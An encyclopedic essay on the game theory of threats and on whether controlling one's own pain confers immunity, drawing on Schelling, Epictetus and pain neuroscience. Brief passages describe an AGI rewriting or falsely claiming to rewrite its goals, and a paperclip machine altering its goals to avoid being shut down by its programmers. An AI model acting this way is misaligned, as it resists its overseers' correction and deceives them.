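# Whether an agent can make itself immune to threats of pain and punishment

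## How a threat works and where it can fail

A threat is an announcement by one party, the threatener, that it will harm another, the target, unless the target meets a demand, even though carrying out the threat would also leave the threatener worse off. Kidnappers, trade unions, litigants and governments with nuclear weapons all make threats. Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to make refusal worse for them. Economists and military strategists in the United States worked out much of the theory in the 1950s, often with nuclear war in mind, and philosophers later asked how a rational agent should respond to threats.

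Some people think an agent could make itself immune to threats. One view is that threats of suffering couldn't coerce a mind that can switch off its own pain. Another is that nobody would threaten an agent firmly committed to refusing, since they would gain nothing by it. Both claims are hard to assess in general because threats and agents vary. It is easier to ask whether a particular threat would work on a particular agent. That depends on what each side stands to gain or lose, and above all on what each expects the other to do.

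### Why threats are hard to believe

By definition, carrying out a threat makes the threatener worse off. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described a threatener as someone who claims he will do something that he would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion came. A householder who tells a trespasser that she will call the police is only giving a warning, in Schelling's terms, because she would want to call them anyway. The threatener wants the target to give in. Once the target has refused, inflicting the harm can no longer achieve that, and it still makes the threatener worse off.

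In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the text of a March 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) described a threat as a game in which the target complies or resists and the threatener accepts or punishes. He argued that because punishing usually leaves the threatener worse off, a threat is inherently somewhat implausible, and the threatener has to find a way to overcome this.

Ellsberg's opening case was a bank robbery, the details of which the mathematician Bill Casselman quotes in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. In December 1958 an elderly woman in New York put a glass of colourless liquid in front of a teller, with a note saying that it was acid, that she would throw it in his face, and that she had two men in the bank. The teller gave her $3,420, though he might have reasoned his way to a refusal. The economist Tim Harford pointed out in a column, republished as InvestSMART's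 *The art of blackmail* (2013), that throwing the acid would have gained her only a longer prison sentence, and that her best response to a refusal was to pick up the glass and try another bank. When the police arrested her at a second robbery, the glass held tap water.

A threat can succeed even when the threatener lacks a reason or the means to carry it out, because the target only has to believe it, or half believe it. A threat is credible in the strict sense when the target believes, for good reason, that the harm will follow a refusal. This distinction matters to an agent hoping to become immune, because if it dismisses every threat it has no good reason to believe, it will still face the credible ones.

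### An example with numbers

Suppose a threatener demands something worth 20 to each side. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 100, of which 70 is suffering and 30 is lasting loss, such as an injury or ruined property. The threatener loses 10 by carrying out the threat, through effort or the risk of retaliation. All gains and losses are measured from a baseline, which is what would have happened without the demand.

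| What happens | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target complies | −20 | +20 |
| Threat, the target refuses, no harm follows | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, the target refuses, the threatener carries it out | −100 | −10 |

The numbers measure how much each outcome matters to each party, scaled so that a one-in-five risk of losing 100 is as bad as a certain loss of 20. Economists call these von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

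Take the target's choice. Let *p* be the chance, as the target judges it, that the threatener will carry out the threat after a refusal. Complying costs 20 for certain. Refusing costs 100 with probability *p*, which is 100*p* on average. The target does better to comply when

100*p* > 20, that is, when *p* > 20/100, or one in five.

Ellsberg called this cut-off the critical risk, and Casselman illustrates it with the same three values, 0, 20 and 100. The cut-off here is only one in five, so even a target who is three-quarters sure that the threatener is bluffing should give in.

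The calculation assumes that a target who complies will not be harmed. Schelling noted that a threat of destruction may deter only if it comes with an implied promise of safety for those who comply. If the target thinks there is a chance *r* of suffering the full harm even after complying, the expected loss from complying is 20 + 100*r*, and the target should comply only if *p* exceeds *r* by more than 0.2. A kidnapper known to kill hostages after collecting the ransom therefore gives families less reason to pay.

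Now the threatener. Let *q* be the chance that the target gives in, and suppose that this threatener always carries out its threats when the target refuses. It gains 20 with probability *q* and loses 10 with probability 1 − *q*. Threatening beats doing nothing when

20*q* > 10(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 10/30, or one in three.

Such a threatener can be refused almost two times out of three and still gain overall, provided that they lose nothing just by making the threat. Schelling noted that a person who makes a threat loses something when it fails, whereas a person who makes a promise loses something when it succeeds.

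Schelling derived both conditions in general form and showed how a threatener can improve on the second. It can bind itself to a lottery, in which a refusal brings the harm with some fixed probability, instead of to certain punishment. In the example, that probability only needs to be above one in five. Just above that level, the threatener loses about 2 on average from a refusal instead of 10, so threatening is worthwhile once 20*q* exceeds 2(1 − *q*), which happens when *q* is above one in eleven. This calculation assumes that the chance of a refusal doesn't depend on how much the threatener has scaled the threat down, which Schelling himself called a somewhat special assumption. Targets have different breaking points, and some who would give in to a threat of certain punishment would take their chances with a lottery.

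Neither threshold depends on whether the target or the threatener would lose more if the threat were carried out. Schelling rejected the view, often held and roughly shared by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, that a threat makes sense only if it would hurt the target more. If a man has really arranged things so that he must blow out his brains over your new suit unless you hand him the last slice of toast, you will hand him the toast, even though he would lose more than you. In the running example, if the threatener would lose 200 instead of 10 by carrying out the threat, twice the target's loss, making the threat is still worthwhile as long as the target gives in more than ten times out of eleven. A larger loss does make the threat harder to believe, but the threatener may be able to make it credible again.

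*Factors of extortion scenarios* likens the payoffs of extortion to those of bargaining over gains from trade. Compared with the worst row of the table, compliance leaves the target 80 better off and the threatener 30 better off. A target who is certain of being punished for refusing therefore has a reason to comply. The threatener could also have demanded more, since such a target would give up anything worth less than 100. The same work adds that a model of a single encounter between two parties leaves out what their behaviour signals to others. A threatener with a reputation to keep up may lose less than 10 overall by punishing, and a target who expects more threats may lose more than 20 by complying.

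### Where the threat can break down

The figure of 100 is how much the harm matters to the target. If it matters less, the critical risk rises, and if it matters less than 20, no probability is high enough to make compliance worthwhile. For example, a threat to burn down a house does little to an owner who is about to demolish it. Supporters of the claim about switching off pain hope to lower the figure by removing the 70 units of felt suffering.

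A target may also refuse no matter how great the threatened harm. It may have bound itself to refuse, or be too stubborn to calculate, like the agents that the philosopher Derek Parfit called threat-ignorers. Or it may be unable to comply. Schelling mentions a robber whose rich victim is carrying no cash. The secret ballot protects voters in a similar way, because they cannot prove to a threatener that they voted as told. For all such targets *q* is zero, and a threatener who always punishes refusal expects to lose 10 by threatening them.

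That expectation protects the target only if the threatener has it. Suppose the target is certain to refuse, but the threatener thinks it is as likely to give in as to refuse. The threatener then expects to gain 5 on average (half of 20, less half of 10), so it binds itself and makes the threat. The target refuses, and both get the payoffs in the bottom row of the table. The threat has failed in the sense that the threatener got nothing, but the target has still lost 100. Anyone asking whether an agent is immune to threats therefore has to say whether they mean immune to coercion or immune to harm, because an agent that can't be coerced can still be easy to hurt.

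A reputation for refusing deters threateners who would lose something if their threats failed, but it does less to stop bluffers. The one-in-three threshold applies to a threatener who always carries out its threats. One that is free to walk away, like the woman with the tap water, loses nothing in the example by trying, so it will threaten any target with even a slight chance of giving in. A target who recognises a bluff, however, has little to fear from it.

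Last, the target may not expect the harm to follow. In the table, once the target has refused, the threatener finishes at 0 if it does nothing and at −10 if it carries out the threat, so it will do nothing. A target who knows this puts *p* at zero and refuses, and a threatener who knows that the target understands this has no reason to make the threat. Strictly, then, the example as described contains no working threat. For the threat to work, something has to give the target reason to put *p* above one in five.

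### How commitment helps either side

Ellsberg listed four ways to supply that reason. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it will lose by backing down, leave the target unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. Ellsberg added that Hitler's irrationality was real. Because the critical risk is so low, modest doubts can be enough. If the target thinks that one threatener in four has truly bound itself, and cannot tell which, *p* is 25 per cent and giving in is the better choice.

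The first two methods are forms of commitment, an arrangement that fixes what an agent will do later, even if it would then prefer otherwise. The forfeit shows this most clearly. Suppose the threatener deposits 15 with a third party and will lose the deposit if it backs down after a refusal. It would then lose 15 by backing down but only 10 by punishing, so it will punish. With a deposit of 6, it would still rather back down, and a target who can work this out will refuse. Schelling made the same point about commitments in general, that a penalty too small to change the decision only imposes a loss on the agent who arranged it.

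Most real commitments are less tidy. Schelling's examples include staking one's reputation, handing the decision to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat, and driving too fast to stop. Each leaves the target with the last chance to avoid the damage. Emotion may also help commit a threatener. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) modelled anger that depends on people's prior expectations and showed that, in such a model, stating a threat can itself create a credible commitment. They report that the theory was supported by an experiment in which only some participants could send messages. If they are right, a human threatener may be less free to abandon a threat than the table suggests.

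A threatener who sincerely intends to punish, but who will reconsider after a refusal, has not made a commitment. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nations have bluffed, but have also made threats in earnest and changed their minds when the time came to carry them out.

The target can use the same device by binding itself to refuse before any threat arrives. This sets *q* to zero, so a threatener who knows about it and would have to punish refusals will leave the target alone. A time lock on a bank vault, for example, makes it pointless to threaten the manager, who cannot open the door. Schelling noted that some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver does not control the alarm and locks. The lock alone would keep the cargo safe, but the driver needs the sign because a robber who does not know about the lock will still threaten him.

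The sign matters because both thresholds depend on beliefs. The target acts on its own estimate of *p*, and the threatener on its own estimate of *q*. An arrangement that nobody knows about removes a choice without changing those estimates. Schelling gives the example of a house buyer who would pay up to $20,000 but makes an enforceable $5,000 bet that he will pay no more than $16,000. If the seller learns of the bet in time and believes it, she does best to accept $16,000. If she doesn't, she may hold out for $19,000. The buyer would gladly have paid that before the bet, but now it would cost him $24,000 in total, which is more than he is willing to pay.

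For the same reason, Schelling advises a target to show that it won't give in before the threatener commits, since being stubborn or out of reach does no good once the threat is fixed. A target that convinces the threatener in time avoids the threat, but if it fails, both sides risk the worst outcome.

Even a commitment that both sides know about must still hold when the party who made it wants to drop it. After a refusal, punishing would leave the threatener 10 worse off and the target 100 worse off, so both would gain if the threatener found an excuse not to punish. In the house example, the seller could offer whoever holds the buyer's bet a small sum to cancel it. A target that has sworn to refuse has the same problem when it faces a threatener certain to punish, because it would lose 20 by breaking its word and 100 by keeping it.

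## The argument that control over pain defeats threats of suffering

An agent that has sworn to refuse a threat may still want to give in when the harm is about to arrive. The ability to turn off its own suffering looks like a good defence because the agent would then not mind the harm and would prefer to refuse anyway. It would seem to have no need of oaths, reputations or time locks.

### The argument in four premises

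The argument runs as follows.

1. A threat of suffering gives an agent a reason to comply only because the agent expects to suffer if it refuses.
2. The agent can stop its own suffering at will.
3. It will still have that power when the threatener carries out the threat.
4. The threatener knows all this.

If the first three premises are true and the agent knows this, the threat gives the agent no reason to comply. If the threatener knows this too, it has nothing to gain by making the threat, so the agent will never receive one.

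These premises are a reconstruction. Parts of the argument appear in ancient philosophy, in writing about artificial intelligence and in science fiction, but no published version seems to include all four.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) make the closest modern argument in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They consider how an artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's, might protect itself from blackmail. One way is to publicly rewrite its own goals so that it would count giving in as a great loss. Blackmailers who believed that it would never give in would probably leave it alone. In the running example, such a machine raises its loss from complying, which was 20, until complying is never worthwhile, whereas a pain switch lowers the loss from refusing, which was 100. If a threatener goes ahead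 anyway, the rewritten machine therefore loses as much as it would have before, while an agent with a pain switch loses less.

People in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels can switch off pain. TechRadar's *10 top gadgets from Iain M Banks' Culture universe* lists this ability among the things that help them cope with physical injury, but doesn't connect it with threats.

Real people have only limited control over their pain, and a captor who has power over someone's body may also gain control of the switch. Even a switch that worked perfectly and that nobody else could touch would stop only the suffering, not the act that causes it. According to an article on torture in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who could have physically prevented someone from searing his flesh has not undergone torture, because a victim of torture has to be defenceless. A captive with a working switch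 is only partly defenceless, since he can stop the pain but not the burning.

### Epictetus and the tyrant

The oldest version of the argument relies on the agent's judgment of what is bad and doesn't require an ability to switch off pain. Epictetus was a former slave who taught Stoic philosophy in the first and early second centuries. The Stoics held that good and evil lie only in how a person uses their will, and that everything another person can take away is neither good nor bad. In *Discourses*, Epictetus imagines a ruler who threatens to put him in chains, and replies that the ruler may fetter his leg but not even Zeus can overpower his will. When a tyrant threatens to cut off his head, Epictetus answers that the tyrant is threatening his head. If Epictetus feels that such things do not concern him, he can say of the tyrant that "he does not threaten me at all".

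An exchange reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Epictetus on one’s inner freedom that is immune to external coercion* comes even closer to the modern argument. A pupil says that someone can compel him by threatening death or fetters. Epictetus asks whether he would still take any notice of that person if he despised both, and the pupil says no.

A Stoic still feels pain but denies that it is an evil, whereas an agent with a pain switch can accept that pain is an evil and turn it off. Epictetus did not claim that he could stop pain. He allowed a man with a headache to groan, as long as he did not groan inwardly, and said that, given the choice, he would take pleasure over pain. He argued that blows are not intolerable by nature, pointing to the Spartans, who endured whipping once they had learned to see it as reasonable.

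The Stoic defence covers exile, poverty and death as well as pain, so it is much broader than the modern switch, which covers only pain. It is also much harder to achieve, because the agent has to stop regarding any of these things as bad.

Epictetus did recognise death as one way to end suffering. He says that he will stay if there is a little smoke in the room and leave if there is too much, because "the door is open", but he thought nobody should choose death for a slight reason. An agent that used death as a defence against threats would lose everything else it cares about.

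Ancient philosophers tested the claim that only the will matters by asking whether a good man could be happy on the rack. The Stoics said that a wise man could. Aristotle had already rejected the idea in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he said that people who call such a man happy are talking nonsense. He argued that happiness consists in using one's abilities without hindrance, which requires a sound body, some possessions and reasonable luck.

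Aristotle thought pain was bad in itself, but this objection doesn't depend on pain. A man who felt nothing on the rack would still be tied to it, unable to do anything he valued, and he might never walk again. So the objection also applies to the modern argument, even though its supporters, unlike the Stoics, accept that pain is bad.

The Stoic can answer that bodily injury is not an evil either. But the same reasoning led Epictetus to compare the destruction of Troy, with all its dead, to the burning of storks' nests. He also mocked Epicurus for advising people not to bring up children, saying that nobody could follow this advice after seeing their own child fall over and cry. If he was right about that, a threatener could exploit parents' concern for their children. Perhaps a perfect Stoic could love a child without thinking its death an evil, but few people could do this and many wouldn't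 want to.

Indifference to possessions also weakens the motive for refusing. Epictetus would take off a senator's tunic if the emperor ordered it, and would agree not to live in Rome if told to leave. When a thief stole his lamp, he concluded that the thief had harmed himself by becoming a thief. But he would refuse to shave off his beard, which marked him as a philosopher, even if the alternative were losing his head. In the example, a Stoic who counts property as nothing reduces the 20 as well as the 100. It may be impossible to frighten such a person into doing wrong, but he might well hand over his purse to a robber.

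### How much a threatener can still extort

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) says that threats work only when they involve something the agent values. Avoiding suffering is one of many such things. For example, as more of daily life moves online, a firm that controls an essential service can get personal data from its users by threatening to lock them out, without inflicting any pain.

The premise that a threat works only through expected suffering is more plausible when the threat is of pain alone. But few real threats are like this, because most ways of causing severe pain also cause damage. In the running example, a perfect switch removes the 70 units of suffering but leaves the 30 units of lasting loss.

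The original demand was for something worth 20. A target with the switch does better to comply when

30*p* > 20, that is, when *p* > 20/30, or two in three,

where *p* is again the target's estimate of the chance of harm. Without the switch the cut-off was one in five. This is a real improvement, because a threatener that could once succeed with a rather doubtful threat now has to be quite convincing. But if the target is sure that the harm will follow, it should still hand over the 20.

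The most that a threatener can extort is a little less than the expected loss from refusing.

| Chance that harm follows a refusal | Limit on the demand without the switch | Limit on the demand with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 15 |
| 100% | 100 | 30 |

The switch cuts the limit by 70 per cent in every row. It would cut the limit to zero only if the threatened harm were entirely suffering.

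The table assumes that the switch doesn't change how much the target loses by complying. That is reasonable if the threatener demands money, but it can also demand unpleasant work. Suppose the target loses 20 by doing the work, and 15 of that is unpleasantness. If the target can switch off the unpleasantness, it loses only 5 by complying and 30 if the threat is carried out, so it should comply when *p* is above 5/30, or one in six. Without the switch, it should comply only when *p* is above one in five, so the switch makes it slightly easier to coerce. The same thing happens whenever suffering makes up a larger share of what the threatener demands than of what it threatens.

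Agents that feel no pain can still be vulnerable to threats. Miller and colleagues describe a machine whose only original goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It changes its goals because it expects its programmers to turn it off otherwise. Later it begins to worry about blackmail, because anyone who could credibly threaten to destroy a large number of paperclips could force it to change its goals again. The machine doesn't need to feel anything for such a threat to work, because it can still lose something it is trying to get.

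*Against Coercion* (2026) describes an intelligent being that wakes to find that its designers will destroy it unless it adopts their values. The paper predicts that such a being would respond mainly with mistrust and would not adopt the values wholeheartedly. This casts doubt on how much a threat can achieve, since a threatener may be able to force an action but not a sincere change of mind. It does not support the idea that the threat would have no effect, and turning off pain would not prevent the destruction.

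### How a threatener would adapt

A threatener that knows about the switch can ask for less. Suppose the target thinks there is an even chance that harm will follow a refusal. The threatener could have asked for 49 before the target had the switch, and can now ask for 14. It still loses 10 whenever it has to punish a refusal. On average, it gains from asking for 49 if the target gives in more than 10/59 of the time (about 17 per cent), but it gains from asking for 14 only if the target gives in more than 10/24 of the time (about 42 per cent). Some threateners will therefore give up. Others will give up because the smaller demand doesn't cover the cost of setting up the threat. If a kidnapping costs 20 to organise, a ransom of 49 covers it but a ransom of 14 doesn't.

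A threatener can also choose a different harm if an agent guards only against pain. Epictetus warned that someone who values their body or possessions shows others how to control them, just as a snake that draws in its head shows people where to strike. He added that "whatever part you choose to guard, that part your master will attack". He meant this as advice to guard nothing that another person could reach.

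Suppose the threatener stops threatening to hurt the target and instead threatens to destroy 60 worth of its property. The target should then hand over the 20 if it thinks the chance of harm is above one in three. Destroying so much property may be harder or riskier than inflicting pain. If the threatener loses 25 by carrying out the threat, instead of 10, it gains on average only when the target gives in more than about 56 per cent of the time, up from one in three. In that case, being able to switch off pain gives the target some protection, because it forces the threatener to use a method with a higher break-even point. But if the threatener carries out the new threat, the target loses 60, all of it lasting harm, instead of the 30 it would have lost under the old threat with the pain switched off.

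The easiest way to coerce someone who can control their own pain is often to hurt somebody else. The article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a prisoner whom nobody touches, but whose friend is receiving electric shocks in the next room. The philosopher Michael Davis does not think that causing such mental suffering is necessarily torture, but the prisoner still has a reason to give his captors what they want.

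Someone with a switch for his own distress may still be coerced by hurting his friend. If all that bothers him is his own distress at hearing his friend suffer, he can turn it off and refuse to comply. But most people in his position want their friend's pain to stop, and turning off their own distress wouldn't stop it. To remove this reason for complying, the switch would have to stop him caring about his friend. An agent that used the switch this way would be hard to coerce, but it would lose much of what most people want to protect from threats.

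In *I think that preventing suffering is more important than causing happiness*, a story posted on the forum LessWrong, callers tell a man named Eli that they have his son and demand the key to an intelligence system. Eli refuses because he thinks that handing it over would kill hundreds of thousands of people, and that a few hours of his son's suffering, though it breaks his heart, doesn't justify that. The callers then show him a video feed of his son in a simulated environment. The threat doesn't involve Eli's own pain, and his refusal leads the callers to look for something worse to do to the boy.

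### Whether the threatener knows

So far the threatener has known about the switch. If it doesn't, it will act as if the target could suffer. Suppose the threatener has bound itself to punish any refusal, and the target knows this. The threatener believes the target would lose 100 by refusing, so it demands 90. An ordinary target would give in. A target with a hidden switch would lose only 30 by refusing, so it refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat and loses 10. If the threatener had known about the switch, it could have demanded 25, the target would have agreed, and both would have been better off.

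The hidden switch has still helped, because the target loses 30 instead of 90. If the threat had been pure pain, the target would have lost nothing. But it would have received the threat anyway, so the argument's second conclusion, that nobody will threaten such an agent, would be false.

An agent could tell people about its switch to deter threats, but everyone has a reason to claim to have one. Similarly, Miller and colleagues point out that a machine that gains by rewriting its goals would gain even more if it could convince others of the change without making it. Others should expect false claims and look for evidence that is hard to fake.

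The example can be used to work out how much doubt the protection can survive. Among those who claim to have a switch, let *x* be the share who are lying. If the threatener asks everyone for 25, they all pay. If it asks for 90, the liars pay, and those who really have a switch refuse, at a cost to the threatener of 10 each time. The larger demand does better on average when

90*x* − 10(1 − *x*) > 25, that is, when *x* > 0.35.

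A threatener who thinks that more than 35 per cent of such claims are false will therefore ask for 90 and end up harming everyone whose claim was true. To avoid this, an agent has to persuade the threatener that its claim is less than 35 per cent likely to be false, which may require proof.

A machine might be able to prove that it feels no pain. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could let others read its code, or submit to a program that examines the code and reveals only the machine's goals. A person would find this much harder to prove, since someone who feels pain but has great self-control may look exactly the same. A threatener may hurt the person a little to find out.

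If agents with a pain switch could easily prove that they had one, an agent that kept its switch secret would look like an especially good target. Miller and colleagues describe a castle owner who can't lie about how strong the castle is. An owner whose castle is strong will say so, and attackers will therefore take silence as a sign of weakness. Threateners would likewise assume that any agent that offered no proof could suffer.

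A threatener may go ahead even when they know the target will refuse. Epictetus tells of Helvidius Priscus, a Stoic senator whom the emperor Vespasian forbade to speak his mind in the senate. Helvidius said he would speak if anyone asked his opinion. When Vespasian threatened to kill him, he replied that it was the emperor's part to kill and his own to die without fear. Epictetus adds that Vespasian wouldn't have forbidden a more timid man to speak, since such a man would have kept quiet or said whatever the emperor wanted. According to a note in George Long's translation, Vespasian later had Helvidius put to death, probably in a fit of anger, and revoked the order too late.

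Helvidius made it very clear that he would not give in, and he was killed anyway. One explanation is anger, which can lead people to carry out threats that gain them nothing. Another is that killing Helvidius silenced him as effectively as frightening him would have. If so, Vespasian was giving what Schelling called a warning, since he already had reason to do what he said he would. The argument about pain control assumes that the threatener loses by carrying out the threat and gains only if the target gives in. Where that isn't true, a known refusal gives much less protection.

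### Whether punishment can deter a machine

Legal scholars and computer scientists have had a similar argument about machines. The law threatens people with punishment partly to deter wrongdoing. If a machine can't suffer, it is unclear what a court could threaten it with.

In *How do we hold AI itself accountable?* (2018), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that human justice cannot dissuade an artefact at all. She thought that the law works mainly by making the penalties for wrongdoing clear in advance. Prison and fines punish people because humans are deeply averse to isolation and to losing power. Other social animals share this aversion, and even a guppy can die of stress when separated from its group. A programmer can easily make a machine print a plea not to go to jail, but cannot easily give it the aversion that would make the plea sincere.

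Bryson's best example is a robot fitted with a bomb that goes off whenever the robot has been alone for five minutes. Loneliness would then be far more destructive for the robot than for a person, but it wouldn't necessarily give the robot any motive to find company. Bryson asks which part of a smartphone fitted with the same device would know or care, since the alarm clock and address book would work as before.

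Bryson's robot is safer from coercion than an agent with a pain switch. Nothing in the robot counts destruction as bad, so being destroyed is no loss to it, whereas the switch removes only the felt part of the agent's loss. The robot is no safer from harm, however, because the bomb still goes off.

Bryson's argument is stronger for phones than for machines that predict the consequences of their actions and prefer some consequences to others. Bryson says that any aversion to isolation in a machine would result from design decisions, and argues that well-designed systems are modular and so cannot experience an aversion that runs through the whole system. But a threat can influence a machine that has preferences about consequences, whether or not it feels anything. The paperclip machine has no social feelings to hurt, but it would still have a reason to avoid being turned off.

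Abbott (2020), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, took a more favourable view of punishment. He argued that nobody can rule it out with a quick theoretical argument, and that it could bring general deterrence, which means discouraging others from similar wrongdoing. Those others could be people. If a court destroyed a valuable system, the people who had built it or paid for it would lose money, and other owners might take more care. The threat would then work because owners had something to lose, even if the system itself did not.

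This fails when people can make the penalty fall on something they don't care about, as Bryson says they do with shell companies. She fears that businesses would use machines with legal personality in the same way, and concludes that the law should punish the people in control. Abbott reached a similar position. He decided that punishing AI was not justified, because it could be costly and would need radical changes in the law. He preferred modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability. Bryson and Abbott disagree about whether punishing a machine could deter anyone, but both prefer to direct legal threats at people.

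A third view is that a machine could respond to blame without suffering. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay about future military robots, describes a state that its author calls machine guilt. The robot would need to represent that it had done wrong and how serious the wrong was, and this would have to change how it judged similar actions in future. Criticism from humans would trigger this process. The author sees no reason for any of this to be unpleasant, and admits that such robots are a long way off.

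Machine guilt is mainly a way of learning from mistakes, so it differs from giving in to a threat. A robot that corrects itself after criticism hasn't weighed the consequences of refusing against those of complying. But if its designers had also made it able to predict criticism and give weight to avoiding it, the prospect of blame would influence what it did, and it would respond to threats without feeling pain.

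People may also want to punish machines whether or not punishment deters them. Research described by The Gradient suggests that people see robots as able to act but not to feel, and that they connect deserving punishment with the ability to act. In one experiment, every participant won a game, but a robot called Robovie then insisted that they had lost. Afterwards, 65 per cent of them held the robot at least partly accountable, while none said the same of a vending machine. Someone who punishes a machine because it seems to deserve it isn't trying to make it comply, so learning that it feels no pain may not stop them.

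## Whether a mind can switch off its own pain

The argument for pain control works only if an agent can still switch off its pain when the harm arrives. People have some control over their pain. To defeat threats, that control would have to be voluntary, work quickly, remove nearly all of the suffering, and last as long as someone else chose to keep causing severe pain.

### Sensation, affect and the pathway that turns pain down

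Pain has at least two parts. Pain sensation is the perception of where the pain is, what kind it is and how strong it is. Pain affect is its unpleasantness, which makes a person want it to stop. In the study *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) explained the difference to a patient with a standard comparison to a radio. The intensity of pain is like the volume, and its unpleasantness is like how much the sound bothers the listener.

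The 70 units of suffering in the running example are affective. An agent that could turn off only its affect would no longer suffer them, but it would still know that its hand was burning.

The brain can also weaken pain signals before they reach it. Signals from an injured hand enter the spinal cord, where nerve cells relay them upwards. A region of the midbrain called the periaqueductal gray sends messages to the medulla, at the base of the brain, and nerve fibres run from there down to the spinal cord. These fibres can make the relay cells less responsive, partly through the body's own opioids, so that less of the signal gets through. The same pathway can make the relay cells more responsive, which increases pain.

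People can't operate this pathway at will. The periaqueductal gray receives much of its input from parts of the brain that deal with danger and expectation. A soldier may not notice a wound until the battle is over, and someone who believes that an inert cream is an anaesthetic often feels less pain, but neither of them chose to block the pain. Similarly, most people can raise their heart rate by imagining something frightening, but not just by deciding to.

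Indirect methods such as hypnosis can still affect the nervous system below the brain. *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation* (1998), a symposium paper from the neuroscientist Pierre Rainville's research group, cites an experiment in which hypnotic pain relief weakened a reflex that runs through the spinal cord. Words had apparently changed how the body handled the signal, not just how people described their pain.

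Someone making a threat is trying to get the target to expect harm, and dreading a painful event tends to make it hurt more. Intense fear can instead dull the pain, but the target can't choose which effect occurs.

### People who feel pain without minding it

The most striking evidence that people can feel pain without suffering from it is pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage. Unlike people born unable to feel pain, these patients usually notice painful stimuli and often call them painful, but don't seem to mind them. One patient in the 1930s said, "it hurts a bit, but it doesn't bother me". *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30.

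*Asymbolia for pain* (Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda, 1988) describes six patients with brain damage. Five had had strokes, and one had had a bleed in the brain after an injury. None pulled away from painful stimuli anywhere on the body, and their emotional reactions to the stimuli were weak, absent or out of place. They didn't react to threatening gestures either, and five ignored spoken threats. In all six, the damage included the insula, a region deep inside the side of the brain. Berthier and his co-authors suggested that the damage had cut the connection between the areas that sense pain and the limbic system, which is involved in emotion.

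The tests listed in *Pain Asymbolia is Not Pain* (Griffith and Kind, 2023) include pinpricks, pinching, bending joints too far and squeezing the Achilles tendon, and some of the patients laughed. Berthier's team also gave electric shocks of increasing strength to three of the patients and to five people without the condition. On average, the patients first called the shock painful at 5.1 milliamps, compared with 3.9 for the others. The patients did eventually find the shocks intolerable, but the further increase this took was more than seven times as large as it was for the others.

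Philosophers disagree about what these patients have lost. Nikola Grahek, who made the condition well known in philosophy, thought they felt pain without its unpleasantness. He believed that pain has several parts and that the damage had removed one of them. Klein (2015), in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argued that the patients had lost a general capacity to care about their bodies. In *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome?*, Klein and Duval (2023) point out that such patients are also reported to be indifferent to loud noises and oncoming trucks, so the problem doesn't seem confined to pain.

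If Grahek is right, removing the 70 units of suffering could in principle leave an agent that still cares about the 30 units of lasting loss. That agent should give in to a sufficiently credible threat of injury. If Klein is right, the patients ignore threats because they no longer care what happens to their bodies, and they would ignore a threat of painless injury too.

One of the tests by Berthier's team favours Klein. The researchers threatened to put needles in the patients' eyes, and someone who merely didn't mind pain would still want to keep their sight. But several patients had other problems after their brain damage, including a tendency to ignore one side of space, and some may not have fully understood what was happening.

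Griffith and Kind doubt that the patients feel pain at all. They note that one of the first patients, when pricked with a pin, said that it hurt, that she didn't know what it was, and that perhaps her heart hurt. In a 1931 study of ten patients, five recovered their reactions to pain as they recovered their understanding of language. Two said they remembered someone inflicting the pain but had not felt it.

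Duval and Klein (2025), in *Pain Asymbolia Is Probably Still Pain*, reply that some patients had no trouble with language, and that nearly all of them acknowledged pain in at least one test. They add that people given morphine often report for a while that their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Morphine is also a more practical defence than brain damage, though a captive would need access to it. Whether what remains counts as pain matters little to someone hoping to resist threats, as long as they don't suffer.

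It is less clear that anyone could produce this state reliably, even by surgery. According to the review *Pain Perception and Modulation*, damage to the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the middle of the brain, reduces the emotional side of pain but spares the sensation. Feinstein and colleagues tested this claim by studying a man they call Roger. A brain infection at 28 had destroyed 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex, 90 per cent of his insula and all of his amygdala, another region involved in emotion. If these regions produced the suffering in pain, he should have suffered little.

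Roger, by then 55, put a hand in water at 0°C four times. Three times he gave his pain the highest possible rating, and the fourth time he pulled out just before reaching it. He lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. Feinstein's team concluded that the missing regions are not needed for suffering and may do more to control it. Roger is only one patient, and his brain had had 27 years to adapt, but his case makes it harder to believe that pain affect has a single location where it could be turned off.

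Feinstein's team also reports that nobody has replicated the 1988 finding of asymbolia after insula damage, which was based on patients tested soon after their strokes. Whatever explains asymbolia, none of these patients chose it or could turn it on and off. They may have been hard to coerce with pain, but they seemed unable to learn how to protect themselves, so they were easily hurt.

### Hypnosis and meditation

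Hypnosis looks more like a switch, because it can raise or lower the unpleasantness of pain within a single session. For *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997), Rainville and his colleagues scanned the brains of hypnotised people while exposing them to painful heat. They sometimes suggested that the heat would feel more unpleasant and sometimes less. Ratings of unpleasantness followed the suggestions, while ratings of intensity hardly changed. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex also changed, but activity in the primary somatosensory cortex, which helps register a sensation's location and strength, did not.

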